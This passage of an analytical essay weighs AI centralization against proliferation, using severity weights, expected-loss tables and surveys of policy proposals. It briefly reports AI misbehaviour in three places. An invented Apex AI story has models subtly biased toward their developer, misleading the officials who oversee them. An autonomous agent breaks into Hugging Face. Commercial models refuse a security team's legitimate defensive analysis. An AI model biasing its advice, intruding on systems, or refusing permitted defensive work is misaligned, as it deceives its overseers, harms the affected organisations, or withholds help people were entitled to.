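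The severity weight cannot represent this objection. A project that was certain never to become tyrannical would carry no tyranny loss at any weight. The objection applies to that project too. One way to include it is to add a fixed cost, k, to the loss from centralizing:

w* = (p_D − p_C − b − k) / (q_C − q_D)

With the illustrative numbers and b at zero, setting k to 3 lowers w* from 1 to 0.4. Ruth would then oppose centralizing, even though she still thinks tyranny is only half as bad as catastrophe and has not changed any of her probabilities.

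Others would treat the objection as a constraint, meaning a limit on what anyone may do regardless of the totals. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, and they don't reach this view by assigning the killing a very large negative value. Someone who sees world-dominating power the same way would refuse to build it even if w were zero. A less absolute version would allow building it only to prevent something terrible, such as a catastrophe with a probability above 20 per cent. The probability in the base example is 8 per cent, so the constraint would hold.

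The objection is weaker than it appears for two reasons. First, many forms of centralizing would not give anyone the power to take over the world. A licensing office that can block a new model, for example, has far less power than that. Second, decentralizing would create the same power if one of many competing developers pulled ahead. If the chance that someone acquires it is 50 per cent under centralizing and 10 per cent otherwise, centralizing adds only 40 percentage points, so a k of 3 shrinks to 1.2 and Ruth would support centralizing again.

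Decentralization also leaves people at the mercy of others. If thousands of strangers could each start a pandemic, everyone's life would depend on their restraint. This may not count as domination in Pettit's sense, because none of those strangers could govern anyone. But a person who wants security from arbitrary power has reason to dislike both this situation and tyranny.

A related argument bears on the probability q_C. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they depend on others, who can criticize them, refuse to work with them or vote them out. Great power removes those pressures, and it attracts people who want power for its own sake. The founders' good intentions may therefore be a poor guide to how a project will act ten years later. Having several projects would help if they did not collude. Someone could accept all of this and still think that a single project is the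 least bad option, and people who build one while acknowledging what is wrong with it may take more care to limit its power.

### Wide access as a defence

Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a "Singleton" future with a "Plural" one. Naam uses "Singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does, to mean a single ultra-powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who also happened to build it first. In the Plural future, almost everyone has access to many powerful AI systems. Naam expects accidents and malicious use, as with the printing press and the internet, but thinks wide access would make society more resilient overall.

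Nearly all of Naam's argument concerns probability. He says that plural societies have lasted longer and done more for their people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He says little about how bad tyranny would be compared with the end of civilization. He places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to centralize power, and argues that they need extremely strong evidence because the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history.

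History supports the fear of tyranny, but every tyranny it records ended, so permanent tyranny is as hypothetical as runaway AI. Naam places the burden of proof on those who fear that AI itself will escape control, but the case for centralizing can rest instead on the threat from terrorists, who have tried to commit mass murder and have been limited mainly by their skills. One reader replied to Naam that diversity isn't good in itself, giving a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a counterexample.

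Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, who works with dissidents, makes a more concrete case for wide access in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy. It begins with an activist who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company's servers, where a government might demand them or a spy might steal them. If she downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her own computer, her questions stay there. She also doesn't need a credit card from a bank the company trusts, and billions of people don't have one.

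The foundation has trained dozens of prominent activists to use AI, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein has seen activists use AI assistants to create online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when a government shuts down the internet. He argues that people need AI to fight a dictator who has it.

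If Gladstein is right, restricting open-weight models would make existing dictatorships harder to remove, which raises the chance that one becomes permanent. He doesn't estimate by how much. On severity, he claims that losing open-weight models would do disastrous harm to journalists, democracy and human rights. That harm would begin at once, even if permanent tyranny never followed, so much of it belongs in b.

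Gladstein's examples show that AI helps activists get more done, but not yet that it helps them win. Governments can download the same models and run them on far more computers, and they also control the police. He says models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants his activists rely on, but planning a protest takes much less capability than designing a pathogen. His argument is strongest against a ban on all open-weight models and applies less to a rule that withholds only the most capable ones.

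### How likely is a tyranny that lasts?

In the earlier version of its profile, 80,000 Hours thought Caplan's 5 per cent estimate was much too high, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not be truly perpetual. But it described the estimate as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism", whereas Caplan required a regime to last only a thousand years, so part of the disagreement was about what the number measured.

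The current version of the 80,000 Hours profile omits that criticism and offers its own rough calculation for about the next century. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology will make it possible for a ruler to become entrenched, a 25 per cent chance that someone will then try, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed, which multiply to about 0.3 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent would come to about 0.5 per cent a century if it were spread evenly over a thousand years, so the two estimates are closer than they look. They differ in scope, because the profile also covers a regime that entrenches itself in one large country without ruling the world.

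The profile gives several reasons for the low chance of success. A ruler seeking permanent power would have to dominate rival countries, crush resistance at home and prevent every later change that might weaken the regime's control, and no state has come close to doing this. New technology can also help the resistance, for instance by making information easier to share. And the prospect is so terrible that other countries would probably work hard to stop it.

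Armstrong's doubt that despotism is stable supports the same conclusion. But both arguments draw on a world with many independent states, where Caplan also puts the risk very low. He expects tyranny to last only once rival states are gone, and no modern state has ever been without rivals, so the historical record is not evidence for or against his view.

Small changes in these guesses have large effects. The profile's current estimate is about 1 in 330, roughly ninety times higher than the estimate of about 1 in 30,000 that David Althaus quoted when he responded to it in *David Althaus's Shortform*. Althaus thought the chance that a totalitarian regime would control a non-trivial part of humanity's future was considerably higher than the figure he quoted, though he said he had not thought about it much. He suggested he might disagree with the profile about how strongly other countries would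 resist.

The profile doesn't split the 0.3 per cent between centralized and decentralized AI. If, for illustration, each policy is equally likely and all the risk comes from the centralized one, q_D is zero and q_C is about 0.6 per cent. If centralizing removes 5 points of catastrophe risk over the same century, w* is about 8, and Daniel should support it. With Caplan's figures for world government and the same 5 points, w* is 0.2, and Ruth should oppose it. The choice of estimate matters more here than the difference between Ruth's values and Daniel's.

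The profile makes a stronger claim about severity than Caplan does. It says a permanent totalitarian regime could be as bad as extinction or worse, which means a w of at least 1 for anyone who defines catastrophe as extinction. It still ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because it considers the outcome so unlikely.

80,000 Hours' newer profile, *Extreme power concentration*, places a broader danger among the world's most pressing problems. The danger is that a small number of people will use AI to make all the important decisions about the future, whether or not they rule as totalitarians. This is easier to bring about than totalitarian rule because it doesn't require mass terror or even a coup.

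The profile illustrates it with an invented story. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development into one project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president later tries to block a merger that would make Apex even stronger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal is dropped. The models all run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards the company, but nobody outside has AI good enough to detect the bias. By 2035 the executives have no need to seize control openly, though they could.

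The story shows a weakness in the usual safeguards, though it doesn't show how likely such an outcome is. Six of the nine council members did not belong to Apex and could have outvoted it, but they didn't because everything they knew about the decision came from Apex's systems.

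## The case for partial centralization

Someone who fears both disasters may refuse to choose between the two policies that Ruth and Daniel compare. In June 2026, the academics Asawa and Gonzalez called that choice a false dichotomy in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*. In their account, one camp thinks the most capable models are too dangerous to spread and wants tight control over who can use or build them. The other suspects that talk of danger helps a few companies shut out competitors, and sees open-weight models as a counterweight. Asawa and Gonzalez consider both fears legitimate and think the dispute has crowded out the search for a policy that addresses both.

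One proposal is to create public-interest institutions "between secrecy and unrestricted release". These would do their own research on the most capable AI, train researchers and advise governments, which now get most of their expertise from the companies they regulate. The patent system is one precedent, since it gives inventors temporary protection in return for publishing how their inventions work. Another is nuclear weapons, where governments kept the details of bomb-making secret but independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and challenge official policy.

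In the model, such institutions would mainly lower q_C, the chance of tyranny under centralized control. In the Apex AI story, the six outsiders on the council might have resisted the company if independent experts could have told them that its models were biased. The institutions would fail if companies could still decide which researchers get access, what they may study and when to cut them off, as Asawa and Gonzalez say companies do now.

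*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares the deadlock over AI with the much older tension between liberty and power in constitutional design. Constitutions manage that tension without removing it, and people who want partial centralization of AI still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe and of tyranny to accept.

### The institutional possibility frontier

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) diagrams this kind of decision as a tradeoff between two dangers that every society faces. "Disorder" is harm by private people, such as theft, murder, fraud and the bribing of judges. "Dictatorship" is harm by the state and its officials, such as confiscation, or rules that exist only so that officials can take bribes for waiving them. A state powerful enough to suppress disorder is also powerful enough to harm people in these ways.

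The diagram shows losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis. A downward-sloping curve, the institutional possibility frontier, gives the least disorder a society can achieve at each level of dictatorship. It is steep at first and then flattens, because each increase in state power prevents less disorder than the one before.

Four kinds of institution lie along the curve, in order of increasing state power: private arrangements, independent courts, regulation and state ownership. For example, when a company sells shares to the public under private arrangements, only its need for a good reputation keeps it honest. With courts, investors it has cheated can sue. A regulator can inspect its books in advance, and under state ownership the government handles the sale itself.

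Djankov and colleagues find the best institution by drawing straight lines that slope down at 45 degrees. Every point on a given line has the same total loss, and lines closer to the origin have smaller totals. The best institution is the point where the lowest line that still reaches the curve touches it, and some disorder and some dictatorship remain there.

How well a society can do also depends on where its curve lies, which Djankov and colleagues call its "civic capital". They say Sweden could try either extreme free markets or socialism and still get decent results, while property in Albania would remain insecure even if the country struck a perfect balance.

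On the 45-degree line, one unit of each harm counts as equally bad. Applied to AI, the diagram has the probability of permanent tyranny on the horizontal axis and the probability of proliferation catastrophe on the vertical axis. A line of equal expected loss then falls by w points of catastrophe for each extra point of tyranny, so its slope is −w, and it is at 45 degrees only if w is 1. Ruth's line is half as steep as the 45-degree line and Daniel's is twice as steep, so Daniel's touches the curve further to the left, where tyranny is less likely and catastrophe more likely. Ruth and Daniel can therefore choose different points even if they agree on the whole curve.

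Some economists have objected that the line need not be at 45 degrees even for ordinary harms, because one kind may cost more to deal with than the other. They also doubt that the curve keeps its shape over time. Patriotism can make a planned economy work well for a few years of war, but the same economy would stagnate in a long peace. Similarly, a central AI project that begins in an emergency could have the cooperation of its staff and the public at first, but much less goodwill ten years later.

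Djankov and colleagues also had in mind harms from which a society can recover, such as excessive regulation, which a country can later repeal. If a country misjudges its curve and ends up with a permanent tyranny, it cannot move to another point on it.

### How far to centralize

Suppose a government can centralize AI to any degree, and let c now stand for that degree, from 0 (anyone may hold any model) to 1 (a single project holds all the capable ones). For illustration, let the chance of catastrophe be 10(1 − c)² per cent and the chance of tyranny 10c² per cent. These numbers are separate from the base example. The first steps remove much more risk than they add. Moving from 0 to 0.1 lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.9 percentage points and raises the chance of tyranny by only 0.1 points. The last step, from 0.9 to 1, lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 points and raises the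 chance of tyranny by 1.9 points.

The expected loss is 10(1 − c)² + 10wc². It is smallest where one more small step would remove exactly as much loss as it adds, which happens when 1 − c = wc. The best degree of centralizing is therefore

c = 1/(1 + w)

This is two thirds for Ruth, whose weight is 0.5, and one third for Daniel, whose weight is 2.

| Degree of centralizing | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Ruth's loss | Daniel's loss |
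|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 1/3 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 5 | 6.7 |
| 1/2 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 2/3 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 5 | 20 |

If the government offered only the two extremes, Ruth would choose full centralization, with a loss of 5, and Daniel would choose no centralization, with a loss of 10. Every policy between one third and two thirds centralization is better for both of them than the extreme each would have chosen. At one half, Ruth's loss is only about 0.4 above her minimum and Daniel's about 0.8 above his. They still disagree about the best policy but have much less reason to fight over it.

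### When the halfway policy is the worst one

This result depends on the curve flattening as state power grows, which Djankov and colleagues assume but say need not hold. Price controls, for example, increase both dictatorship, by letting officials set prices selectively, and disorder, by causing queues and bribery. The best institution is never on a stretch where the curve bends the opposite way from what they assume.

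AI could be such a case if only near-complete restriction helps much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10(1 − c²) per cent, so that the first half of the restrictions removes only a quarter of the risk, and the chance of tyranny is 10c per cent. The expected loss is then 10 − 10c² + 10wc. Plotted against c, this curve bends downward, so its lowest point is always at c = 0 or c = 1, whatever the value of w.

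| Degree of centralizing | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of tyranny | Ruth's loss | Loss if w = 1 | Daniel's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 7.5% | 5% | 10 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 5 | 10 | 20 |

A person with a weight of 1 is indifferent between the extremes and thinks the halfway policy is worse than either. Ruth and Daniel would both rather toss a coin between the extremes than accept the halfway policy, because the toss lowers Ruth's expected loss from 10 to 7.5 and Daniel's from 17.5 to 15.

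People can therefore agree on w and on the risks at the two extremes but disagree about compromise because they imagine different curves. Bostrom argues that halving the number of would-be attackers might barely reduce the risk, which suggests the second shape. The first shape fits dangers that grow roughly in proportion to the number of attackers, or that come mostly from a few careless developers whom a licensing office could refuse.

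A government may face dangers of both shapes at once, since ordinary cyberattacks probably resemble the first and engineered pandemics the second. It could then restrict a narrow set of AI's biological skills almost completely and leave most other uses of AI open. This policy would be a compromise overall, even though the rule for each danger might be close to an extreme. It would work only if developers could separate the dangerous skills from the useful ones.

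### Watching without seeing everything

Choosing a value of c means moving along the curve. Other proposals aim to move the whole curve towards the origin, reducing one danger without increasing the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which examines the risks of AI takeover and of human misuse, accepts that open release may sometimes reduce one risk and increase the other. But it suggests that social measures may often reduce both, or at least move them in the same direction.

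Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, propose precise rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. A sniffer dog is an everyday example, because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. Suppose a government wants to know whether anyone is asking an AI model for help with a pathogen. A system with structured transparency would have up to five features:

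- Input privacy means that software can examine the conversations while the people who run it cannot read them.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the resulting report to what innocent users asked.
- Input verification shows that the conversations are genuine.
- Output verification shows that the software ran the agreed test and no other.
- Flow governance settles who can change the rules, for example by requiring several organizations to use their keys together.

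Ordinary surveillance usually lacks these features because information is easy to copy and hard to separate. A bar that needs to know only whether a customer is old enough to drink also sees the address on the driving licence. Appointing a supervisor creates another problem, since the supervisor also sees everything and needs supervising. Trask and colleagues argue that modern cryptography can ease this problem by letting auditors check data they cannot see.

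Structured transparency would lower q_C in two ways. A government watching for terrorists would learn less about its opponents, and outsiders could audit a central AI project without copying its weights, so p_C need not rise. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applies the same framework to AI, to let parties cooperate on an agreed purpose while limiting other uses of the data.

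Some of the methods require heavy computation, but deciding who writes the rules is a harder problem. Trask and colleagues warn that an information flow can be technically perfect and still serve bad ends, so one must ask "ideal for whom?" A ruler could use the same software to search for people planning a protest. The tools also restrict only information, and a project whose AI could defeat an army could take power without reading anybody's messages.

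### Release in tiers

Another approach is to decide how much to centralize each model separately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should publish a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Most models might stay open. Above a danger threshold, developers could share the weights only with vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank shares health data. They could also let researchers experiment with a model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights.

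Partial centralization lowers the chance of catastrophe compared with publishing everything. It adds little to the chance of tyranny as long as the models in the closed tier are only slightly better than the public ones. Özcan and colleagues themselves ask whether future models will become too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them. In that case, c would rise towards 1 without anyone choosing full centralization.

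Tiered release also depends on finding the danger before publication. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* acknowledges that it may be impossible to withdraw an open model afterwards. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they retrain it.

Developers also don't share a common risk threshold, so one permissive developer can undo another's caution. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Chinese company DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks don't measure this danger directly.

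A legally binding threshold would deal with that but could raise the chance of tyranny. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and Washington connections for a demanding certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Critics fear that such rules would entrench the largest companies.

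### Sharing after a delay

Restrictions can also expire. A project could keep its newest model to itself for some months and then have to share it, much as one of the milder designs in Forethought's analysis would require.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that as soon as a company uses a model internally, it should have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. A company with the best coding AI can use it to speed up the rest of its research, and might pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. If its rivals could use the same AI, this advantage would mostly disappear. They would use it through the developer's servers, so the weights would not spread.

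Requiring AI companies to share their AI with rivals would lower the chance of tyranny, both under the decentralized option and under a system with a few licensed holders. The essay lists several possible problems. A company might give its rivals a weakened version or charge an absurd price, and the US government lacks the technical staff to check. The rule would also help lagging companies back into the race, which would probably speed up AI progress in the short term. Society would have less time to prepare defences, which could raise the chance of catastrophe. And because the sharing is mainly among AI companies, it would do little for people who fear all of them.

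Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, would instead require large laboratories to publish small models that imitate their biggest ones, so that outsiders can study safety and how the models work. A model small enough to give an attacker little help also gives little protection against a developer who holds the large one. Asawa and Gonzalez make the same objection to relying on weaker open models.

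The best length for a delay depends on whom it delays. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights or use a foreign rival's model, while a small hospital trying to secure its computers has to wait.

One policy in Commey's model gives selected defenders early access and releases the weights to everyone later. The early access provides a head start only if the defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If both groups progress at constant average rates, the chance of this is

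μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ and λ are the defenders' and attackers' rates per year, and τ is the delay in years. If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), a one-year delay has an 11 per cent chance of working. A longer delay hardly helps, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. If defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5) and attackers about a year (λ = 0.95), a one-year delay has a 70 per cent chance of working.

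Nobody has measured these rates. In the nearest evidence Commey cites, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in tests between January and September 2025. Attackers may therefore not have to wait long for a substitute, at least in cybersecurity.

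Commey also compares early access for defenders with three other policies: keeping a model closed, publishing its weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none. Each of the four is best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent and early access for defenders in 31.3 per cent, so one of these two intermediate policies was best about three quarters of the time. These shares depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations instead of 18.3. Commey's model also has no separate term for political capture of a closed system, the danger that matters most to Daniel.

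### Resilience instead of restriction

If society could withstand attacks, it would have less need to control who holds AI. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies this argument to cybersecurity, where AI can now find software flaws faster than organizations can patch them. It grants that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but argues that restriction provides only a short delay, which governments are wasting. It suggests remedies such as faster patching and systems that recognize intruders by their behaviour, yet the Trump administration proposed cutting 700 million dollars from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget.

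Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports a similar approach called "d/acc". The news site ForkLog describes it as developing open protective technologies that keep a system secure without total centralization.

Resilience lowers the chance of catastrophe under both policies. If it halved both figures in the base example, everyone's expected loss would fall under either policy. The break-even weight w* would also halve, to 0.5, and Ruth would no longer have a reason to prefer centralizing.

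Restricting AI can hinder defence. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Commey recounts that the company's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, so keeping that model internal had not prevented the harm. Commey cautions that the case does not show that publishing the model would have prevented it either.

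The main weakness of resilience is that defences have to keep up with improving models. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that stronger defences could keep the added risk of open release low even as models improve, but warns that many small increases can add up to a large one. Software companies can send out a finished patch in hours, but vaccines take much longer to make and distribute. Resilience to attack also does little to stop a developer who pulls far ahead of the others from seizing power, so q_D stays roughly the same.

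### Who can take the safeguards away

Daniel might like all of these proposals and still reject partial centralization, because whoever holds power can cancel a safeguard that exists only as a policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting rules for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Companies can also drop their own safeguards, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it abandoned its commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Konwinski says that "good intentions are not a governance system," though he accepts that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful and serious.

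Officials can also use a safety measure for other purposes. The Stimson Center reports that in June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it withdrew both models entirely, and customers lost access through a decision they had no part in. The company had recently clashed with the government over military uses of its AI, which the Stimson Center thinks is reason to ask whether the order was partly political.

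Suppose that, on the first curve, where compromise works, Daniel gets his preferred policy, with c at one third, but a later government might remove the limits and centralize completely. His loss is 6.7 if the limits hold and 20 if they don't. If the chance of removal exceeds 25 per cent, he expects to lose more than the 10 he would lose without centralization, so he should refuse any centralization. Ruth has much less to fear, because she already preferred complete centralization to none.

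Ruth worries that the restricted models will leak. Suppose she gets her preferred policy, with c at two thirds, but thieves might steal the models and publish them, which would return the world to full decentralization. Her loss is 3.3 if the restrictions hold and 10 if they don't. If the chance of a leak is above 25 per cent, she should prefer complete centralization, provided it would be secure. Daniel would lose no more from a leak than he would under full decentralization, the extreme he prefers. Two people who could agree on a halfway policy may therefore reject it because each expects it to turn into the extreme they fear.

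Some safeguards are harder to cancel than others. A cryptographic system can require several organizations to act together, and a government would struggle to compel them all if they were in different countries. A developer can much more easily end access through its own servers. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool before the launch of GPT-5.

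Published weights are the hardest kind of model access to take back. That is a serious drawback when a model turns out to be dangerous, but it also keeps a government from easily disarming people who already have copies. An activist with a model on her own computer can keep using it after the rules change. But the government can still stop future releases, and if the central project's models keep improving while nobody publishes new ones, her copy will protect her less each year.

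## How bad permanent tyranny is compared with catastrophe

Every severity weight depends on what a future under tyranny would be worth. Let a future without either disaster be worth 1, extinction 0, and a future under permanent tyranny x. Extinction then costs 1 and tyranny costs 1 − x, so if "catastrophe" means extinction,

w = 1 − x

A weight of 0.5 means the future would keep half its worth under the regime, and a weight of 1 means it would be worth nothing. A weight of 2 means a future under the regime would be as bad as a free future would be good, so it would be better if nobody were alive. Some arguments for these views date from the Cold War, when people debated whether they would rather be "red" (live under communism) or dead.

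### Tyranny as the lesser evil

In 1958 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who helped found Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, wrote that communist domination would be a lesser evil than human extinction if those were the only alternatives left. He was ranking the two outcomes without recommending either, and The Harvard Crimson pointed out that his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* nowhere advocates surrender to the Soviet Union.

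*Quick and the Dead*, from the same debate, contains a more absolute version. People may choose to die so that others can live, but nobody benefits if everyone dies, so having no world can never be better than having one. On this view, w cannot exceed 1 when the catastrophe is extinction. But anyone who holds this view without exception must also prefer a world in which everyone is tortured forever to an empty one.

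Russell's own reason for wanting humanity to survive depended on its future. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he imagines the last man pleading for the species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived with hardship and too much work, so the man cannot claim that human life has been happy. He appeals instead to what people might still achieve in knowledge, art and love if they had time. That is a good reason to prefer a temporary tyranny over extinction, but a much weaker reason to prefer a permanent one, which could prevent those achievements forever.

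The philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) doubted that people under a communist world government could free themselves. Like Caplan, he pointed out that no free rival countries would be left to sustain resistance, as they had against Hitler. He also expected a communist dictatorship to run a fake underground to catch opponents. If it alone had nuclear weapons, he argued, it could threaten to destroy a town unless the town handed over its resistance fighters, and people who had disarmed to avoid nuclear war would have the same reason to obey. Communist rule in eastern Europe later collapsed, but those governments never had a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

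In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) bases his argument on how many people might live in the future. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, 100 trillion more people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Like Bostrom, Huemer concludes that close monitoring of everyone may become necessary, but he says this should include officials. He asks readers to suggest a better solution.

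Huemer adds that his title exaggerates, and that no interesting argument supports concentration camps or a ban on criticizing the government, so his argument concerns a regime with a high x. The large number of future lives multiplies the losses from both extinction and tyranny, so it does not by itself make extinction worse. If constant monitoring reduced the value of each life by a tenth, the loss over a million years would equal 10 trillion lives, and w would be 0.1 however many people there were.

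### Tyranny as equally bad

If extinction is so terrible because humanity loses its future, a permanent tyranny could be about as bad. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity can lose its potential in three ways: extinction, a collapse of civilization from which it never recovers, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but in a terrible form "with little or no value". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described the permanent collapse as a world in which people must live as foragers forever, and the dystopia as "a world in chains".

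On Ord's description, x is close to zero and w is close to 1. A person can reach that weight without thinking that life under the regime would be miserable, because x compares it with the future that people would otherwise have had. If people under the regime live about as well as they do today, someone who expects a free future to be twice as good as the present would set x at 0.5, and someone who expects it to be a hundred times as good would set x at 0.01. The better someone expects a free future to be, the less the survival of people under a tolerable tyranny reduces w.

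### Tyranny as worse than extinction

w exceeds 1 only if life under the regime contains more bad than good. 80,000 Hours thinks this is possible and points out that AI systems or simulated people might be able to feel. A regime might find simulated people even easier to control, because it could reset the simulation to a moment before it began to lose control. It might also be able to create far more of them than there are humans.

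Fanatical regimes can maintain technology and even advance it, so rulers cruel enough to do this would not necessarily be too irrational to manage advanced technology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a forum essay, gives the example of the Nazis, who burned books and believed in racial pseudoscience, yet ran trains, a bureaucracy and an industrial economy efficiently.

Whether the bad would outweigh the good also depends on how bad people think extreme suffering is compared with how good ordinary life is. Suppose a regime tortures 1 per cent of its subjects, and the other 99 per cent have lives half as good as free ones. The bad outweighs the good only if a tortured life is more than about 50 times as bad as a free life is good. If the regime tortures 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 4.5 times. Some people would accept even the higher ratio, because they think no amount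 of mild contentment can make up for torture.

Christianity Today (1958) objected to Russell's ranking on religious grounds. Under the heading "The Flight From Martyrdom", it called the willingness to accept domination "an all-time low for moral expediency". Many traditions admire people who die rather than betray their beliefs. But martyrs choose death for themselves, while a government that risks the end of the world also risks the lives of children and of people who do not share its beliefs.

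### Whether rulers would be kind

Rulers who could not be removed might still treat people well. Another forum essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that most people could live extraordinarily well even if a handful of politicians and executives controlled almost all labour. With superintelligent AI, keeping everyone in comfort would take only a tiny share of economic output, so it would be enough if a few of the rulers cared slightly about the public.

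Competition might still favour rulers who spent nothing on the public. The author replies that a generous ruler with a weapon nobody can defend against could deter the others, as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the United States. Extreme inequality would remain, but the author does not think it harmful in itself. Elon Musk could afford to send his children to university for millions of years, and that takes nothing away from someone who went for four years on a scholarship. The author would still prefer to guarantee everyone's welfare and political rights from the start.

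A commenter came to nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that people also have an urge to dominate others, which in many of them is stronger than their altruism, and that their subjects might not be free to leave. According to the commenter, ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. Being useful had never protected them, since a slave can dig up diamonds and remain a slave. In North Korea, for example, weapons protect the government, and citizens have nothing comparable to use against it. Comfort would not last either, because the rich turn money into power through lobbying and control of the media.

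The commenter concludes from this that it is good for many people to have cheap weapons that are hard to defend against. That remedy is very close to the proliferation that worries supporters of centralization, and a pathogen would threaten other citizens as much as it threatened the rulers. The doubts about kindness are harder to dismiss, because automation would make both generosity and cruelty easier.

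Suppose, for illustration, that kind rulers would leave the future worth 0.8, for a weight of 0.2, and cruel ones would make it worth −1, for a weight of 2. The average weight is then below 1, the weight of extinction, as long as the chance of cruel rulers is less than 44 per cent. If cruel rule deserved a weight of 10, that limit would drop to 8 per cent. A person can therefore think that rulers would probably be kind and still judge permanent tyranny worse than extinction on average.

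Anyone who would not call a regime of kind rulers a tyranny should leave it out of q_C, the chance of tyranny under centralized control, and should not also lower w for the same reason.

### Dark ages and lasting ruin

Ord distinguishes an unrecoverable dystopia from a long but temporary tyranny by asking what chances humanity has left when the regime ends. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he writes that a dystopia can count as an existential catastrophe if entering it was "a crucial negative turning point" that closed off almost all of humanity's potential, so that when the regime falls, extinction or collapse is much more likely than recovery. It doesn't have to last millions of years or be impossible to escape. A dystopia that lasts until some outside force destroys humanity also counts. If all of humanity's chances remain open afterwards, Ord calls the period "a dark age in our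 story".

Two regimes that last equally long can therefore do very different amounts of damage to humanity's prospects. For example, humanity might have a 60 per cent chance of a good long-term future before falling under one of two regimes, each lasting 300 years. The first is brutal but leaves schools, industry and scientific knowledge behind, and the chance afterwards is 57 per cent. The second breeds its subjects for obedience and wrecks the environment, and the chance afterwards is 3 per cent. The first regime has destroyed a twentieth of humanity's prospects and the second nineteen twentieths, so only the second is an existential catastrophe by Ord's test.

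A regime that left a 30 per cent chance would fail the test, because it would have destroyed half of humanity's prospects, not "almost all" of them. An expected-loss calculation should still count that half.

### How permanence changes the weight

How long a regime lasts still matters to the people living under it, and a longer rule allows more lasting damage. The arithmetic of Somin's fragile democracy applies to tyrannies too. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 years, but only a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting 1,000.

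| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
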